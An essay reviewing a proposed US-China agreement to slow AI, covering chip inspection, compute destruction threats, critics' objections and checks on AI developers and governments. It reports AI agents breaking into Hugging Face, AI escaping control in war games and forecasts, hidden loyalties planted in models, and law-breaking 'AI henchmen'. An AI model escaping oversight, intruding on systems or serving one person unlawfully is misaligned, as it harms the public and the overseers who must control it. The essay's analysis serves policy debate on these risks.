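Inspectors would mainly count chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could require that every new chip go to a licensed data centre. They would trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would find 98.5% of the chips. The owners would move these chips to sites where the other country's auditors could install monitoring equipment.

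The first equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He adds that each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and the other side's first declaration of what it owned.

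Smuggling makes that declaration harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The plan puts China's share of the world's compute at 8% before the deal, so the smuggled chips would be about 2.7% of the world total, nearly twice the 1.5% that the plan assumes inspectors would miss. The comparison is rough, because inspectors would find some of the smuggled chips, and those smuggled by 2025 will be a much smaller share of the total by 2029. Kokotajlo worries more that the Chinese government may not know where the chips are, and so couldn't prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal.

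He also argues that people who fear hidden projects should want a deal more, because if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, companies with nearly all the world's chips could get there in months. That is a good reason to slow those companies down, but it doesn't show that the deal would be safe from a hidden project.

A government might try to avoid inspection by linking ordinary devices to train AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that training one frontier model this way would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to borrow in secret.

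A more efficient algorithm would be harder to guard against. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers who publish everything may discover how to run superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict AI research as governments restrict nuclear secrets. Another reader asked how the deal would survive if only Washington and Beijing had such an algorithm, since each could use it without the other knowing. Kokotajlo was open to tighter limits but thought restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

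### Who would get the AI and the income

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train and sell models. They would have to publish their methods and stay under the same limit, so no company could get far ahead, and people everywhere could use the results. The most capable models would run only in monitored data centres, so customers could use them but not copy them.

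Even at the level of human experts, AI could make economies grow extremely fast, because factories can make chips and robots much faster than the human population grows. Different growth rates would then cause a new problem. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, ten years would multiply their relative size by

(2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9.

The governments in the story therefore limit growth to about one doubling a year by selling a fixed number of permits for chips and robots. The income pays for a citizens' dividend, and foreigners also receive some of it, though less than Americans. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs.

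The dividend rises from $25,000 per American in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. A 64-fold rise in two years is hard to believe. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi thinks the economic forecasts are too optimistic but that the plan would still make sense with much slower growth. That seems right for the plan's limits on AI, which don't depend on the dividend. But if the money came late, people would lose their jobs and the bargaining power that goes with them before they got anything in return.

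### Would governments agree?

The plan puts the chance that governments will adopt something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably expect to win in the long run and don't worry much about losing control of AI. They might change their minds if they concluded that America's larger stock of chips would keep it ahead until superintelligence arrived. American leaders may take the danger more seriously, but they have less reason to stop while they are winning.

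Zvi collects objections from people who doubt that any deal could satisfy both America and China. One critic thinks China would accept equality but not a treaty that kept it behind, and another adds that America would insist on staying ahead. Under the plan, China would come much closer to America but still be behind in 2040, with 20% of the world's compute to America's 35%.

Governments sometimes reverse course quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies in 1941 after years of hostility, and the Trump administration opposed regulating AI until it blocked two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Players in the roughly 100 war games run by AI Futures Project often agreed to shut down AI development, but usually only after an AI had escaped. Players risk nothing in a game, so the games are weak evidence of what real governments would do.

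Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. For example, it could require American companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and only 20% for research and training, down from about half today. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. In the growth equation with λ = 0.7, cutting research compute to 0.4 times its current level reduces the pace to 0.4^0.7, or about 53% of what it was, a slowdown of about 47%. China would probably gain little, because its developers learn so much from American ones.

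Others would rather America keep its lead than negotiate it away. Anthropic argues for strict controls on chip exports to protect that lead. Kokotajlo has no strong view on whether to keep the controls, but he wants governments to enforce them properly or drop them, because poor enforcement leads to smuggling.

### The missing takeover

Another reader of the announcement pointed out that the plan covers many possible futures but leaves out one in which the US government takes over the AI companies. Candidates in the story compete to offer the most dramatic AI policy, and a takeover is easier to explain to voters than a treaty about data centres. The reader also doubted that a government convinced of the dangers of superintelligence would leave it to private companies.

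This is a serious omission. To enforce the deal, officials would need to know where every chip was and be able to stop any training run. They would need the same knowledge and power for a takeover. The plan relies on competing companies to keep power dispersed, and a merger under the president would end that competition. In one of the group's war games, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

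Kokotajlo accepts that publishing research wouldn't be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, though it would make it harder to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI. He suggests a law that lets the president regulate AI but has the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee those decisions. Ramez Naam, a technology writer whom Zvi quotes, calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism" despite its good intentions. He prefers outside audits and competition. Kokotajlo replies that secret racing is more likely to lead to dictatorship, because one person could end up controlling far better AI than anyone else had.

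### What a delay would cost

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it by ten years would lead to many deaths. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI at the level of top experts could cure cancer by 2035, sooner than most people expect a cure without a slowdown. The delay would then cause far fewer deaths, but only if AI at that level is good enough and clinical trials go quickly. A longer delay also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that superintelligence might have prevented.

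Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic whom Zvi quotes, asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making the models of 2026 safe. Researchers have learned a lot about alignment by working with more capable models. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, replies that researchers would pause only once they had AI as good as top human experts, which they could study and get help from.

The value of a slowdown depends mainly on how great the danger would be without one. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not escape human control if the race continued, and he cites a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under the plan. Someone who put the danger without a deal at 10% would have far less to gain, and someone who expected no superintelligence before 2050 would be accepting the drawbacks of a slowdown for no benefit.

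Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, isn't sure which of these worlds he lives in. He suggests that both camps should agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more willing to slow down. Each camp could accept this because it expects events to prove it right. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep such an agreement, since people have ignored many earlier warning signs.

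### Davidson's objection: more chips, faster collapse

While the deal restrained software, companies would keep building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. He expects the world to have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and another 100 times as much by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down, the explosion would be faster by a factor of

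5² = 25 in 2033, and 5⁴ = 625 in 2040.

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. The 14-hour figure is probably much too short, because training runs and experiments take time that extra chips can't remove. But even an explosion that took a month instead of a year would leave other countries very little time to respond.

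The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". New American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The two countries might also build their new data centres within each other's reach, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either could seize the other's without attacking its homeland.

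Davidson doubts that this threat would work. If detecting the cheating took even a few days, the cheater might by then have finished its intelligence explosion, or copied its best models to a safe place and sent troops to guard its data centres. The country making the threat would also have to be willing to carry it out. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear states from attacking each other, but here it would protect the cheater, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy.

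Suppose America cheated on the deal and China stood to lose half of its economy by responding. If the worst outcome of American superintelligence was that China lost everything, China would respond only if it thought the chance of losing everything was more than 50%. Responding would also leave China further behind, because both countries would keep the chips they had before the deal, and America has ten times as many. China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

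Kokotajlo answers that destruction is meant to be very expensive, so that nobody threatens it over a tariff dispute. Diplomats would deal with smaller worries. If other countries thought an American project was probably safe and let it continue, the world would still have had several extra years to prepare. This answer is a reasonable defence against honest disagreement about risk, but a weaker one against a government that cheats in secret.

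Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If the restrictions then collapsed, the result would be less dangerous because companies would need years to build more capacity. Governments could also change their minds more easily, since allowing construction later is simpler than demolishing data centres.

Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds of AI are riskier than more copies of a familiar kind. Today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. A more efficient model might reason in strings of numbers that nobody can interpret. With plenty of chips, companies could afford to keep the readable kind even if it cost ten times as much to run. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage but isn't sure which approach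 is safer.

He also worries that the plan would help China, which would gain compute and see every American algorithm. If the deal then failed, China might win the race, and he thinks that would probably make one person dictator of the world. But he expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI taking over by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

### Three priorities for governments

Chan and colleagues propose measures that a government could begin without a treaty. The first priority is to find out more about what AI companies are doing. Companies would have to report figures that forecasters lack, such as how much of their research is done by AI, and explain how they decide to use a new model internally. Governments could also require companies to have outsiders test a model before using it internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as they do at nuclear power stations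 and banks.

Under the second priority, steering, a government could allow further development only if adequate safety measures are in place, or limit how much capabilities may rise within a set time. It could prepare with data-centre operators to pause particular research jobs, and require companies to test some systems on networks with no outside connection. It could also use tax breaks and grants of compute to shift effort towards safety research. Governments could share incident reports with each other and state in advance how they would respond to a rival's intelligence explosion.

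Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government slow every company except a favourite. If officials stopped all but one company for six months, and that company was progressing at ten times today's pace, it would make as much progress as now takes five years. A rule that applied automatically to every company above a published threshold would be harder to abuse than one that let officials choose which companies to slow, though they might still set the threshold to suit a favourite.

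The third priority is adaptation, which covers emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control, defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and faster government decisions. It also includes protecting checks on power through public rules for government AI, AI systems that obey the law, and good AI for people who monitor the government.

### Checks on whoever runs the systems

Anthropic and OpenAI both brought outside evaluators into their companies in autumn 2026, though with limits on what the evaluators can publish.

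Outsiders can supply facts that would otherwise come only from the company. Chan and colleagues' account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face relies partly on an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. But the investigators' report appeared in August, the month after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a one-month delay would span ten months of progress at today's pace.

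Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company released in January 2026 and uses in training, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, just as soldiers, officials and employees can refuse. It tells Claude to judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections or a free press, and is acting openly.

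The constitution also tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and normally ranks this above its other values. Claude can therefore refuse an order but shouldn't stop Anthropic from retraining it. This makes sense while nobody can be sure that a model's values are good, but an executive who controlled training could replace a model that refused. The constitution applies to the general-access versions of Claude, so a specialised version could have different rules.

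OpenAI's Model Spec is less specific about seizures of power. A 2025 version said that humanity should control how AI is used, and ruled out using OpenAI's models to undermine people's autonomy or their participation in civic life. It also put OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers and users. Because OpenAI can rewrite these rules, they restrain its customers more reliably than they restrain the company.

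Publishing such rules lets outsiders notice when a company changes them, but it doesn't prove that a model follows them. Kokotajlo compares the research transparency in Plan A to the ingredient list on packaged food. Experts could look at the training itself and judge whether it rewarded honesty, or loyalty to one company.

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. They are especially concerned about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to one person and willing to break the law for them. The law would impose duties on the AI directly, without giving it rights as a person, and might bar governments from using agents that didn't meet the standard. This would close the gap in a contract for "all lawful uses", where the government promises to obey the law but nothing in the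 AI enforces that promise. The proposal wouldn't prevent abuses that the law allows.

The people who check the government need good AI too. Chan and colleagues suggest buying tools that help the branches of government check one another, and giving citizens' groups early enough access to detect and challenge illegal uses of AI. A legislator's staff could then search thousands of contracts for a secret programme, and a court could test a technical claim without relying on the agency that made it. But a legislature investigating an AI company would be in a weak position if it depended on that company's AI. Using several suppliers, or running an open-weight model on its own computers, would be safer.

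| Check | Whom it restrains | Who could remove it | If the period lasts only months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Executives and researchers | The company, unless a law requires them | Helps if they are already inside and can publish within days |
| Published model rules | Customers, and executives until they retrain the model | Whoever controls training | Helps if the rules carry over to each new model |
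| AI that follows the law | Presidents, officials and company heads | Whoever can retrain or replace it, unless other institutions stop them | Helps if it is in place before AI takes over government work |
| AI for courts, legislatures and citizens | The executive branch and AI companies | Suppliers who cut off access, or officials who block purchases | Finds abuses faster, but people still have to act on them |

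### Few developers or many

Measures against one danger can make another worse. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a choice between control and distribution. People who fear misuse may want to limit the best models to governments and trusted companies, keep research secret and restrict open-weight models, while people who fear concentrated power may want the opposite.

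If there were only three AI developers, a government could put inspectors in all their buildings and quickly halt a dangerous training run. But the heads of those companies would control most of the world's best AI, and a president who won them over or replaced them would control all their AI. With 50 developers in 20 countries, taking over would be harder, but each developer would have more rivals to race against, and one careless company or one customer who wanted to make a biological weapon could be enough to cause a disaster.

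Plan A would allow many developers but limit the number of places where they could train and run the best models. The companies would compete, publish and sell to everyone, while inspectors watched the data centres. This would ease the trade-off between slowing development and spreading power, but power would lie with whoever licensed the chips.

How a government can stop AI development also affects how easily it can favour one company. Buterin prefers a button that stops everyone to one that lets its owner stop only its enemies. Under compute destruction, a government that shut down its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, so it couldn't use that power to help a favourite company without serious harm to itself. An office that approved training runs one at a time could help a company without that risk. But Davidson points out that a government might not press such a damaging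 button even when it should.
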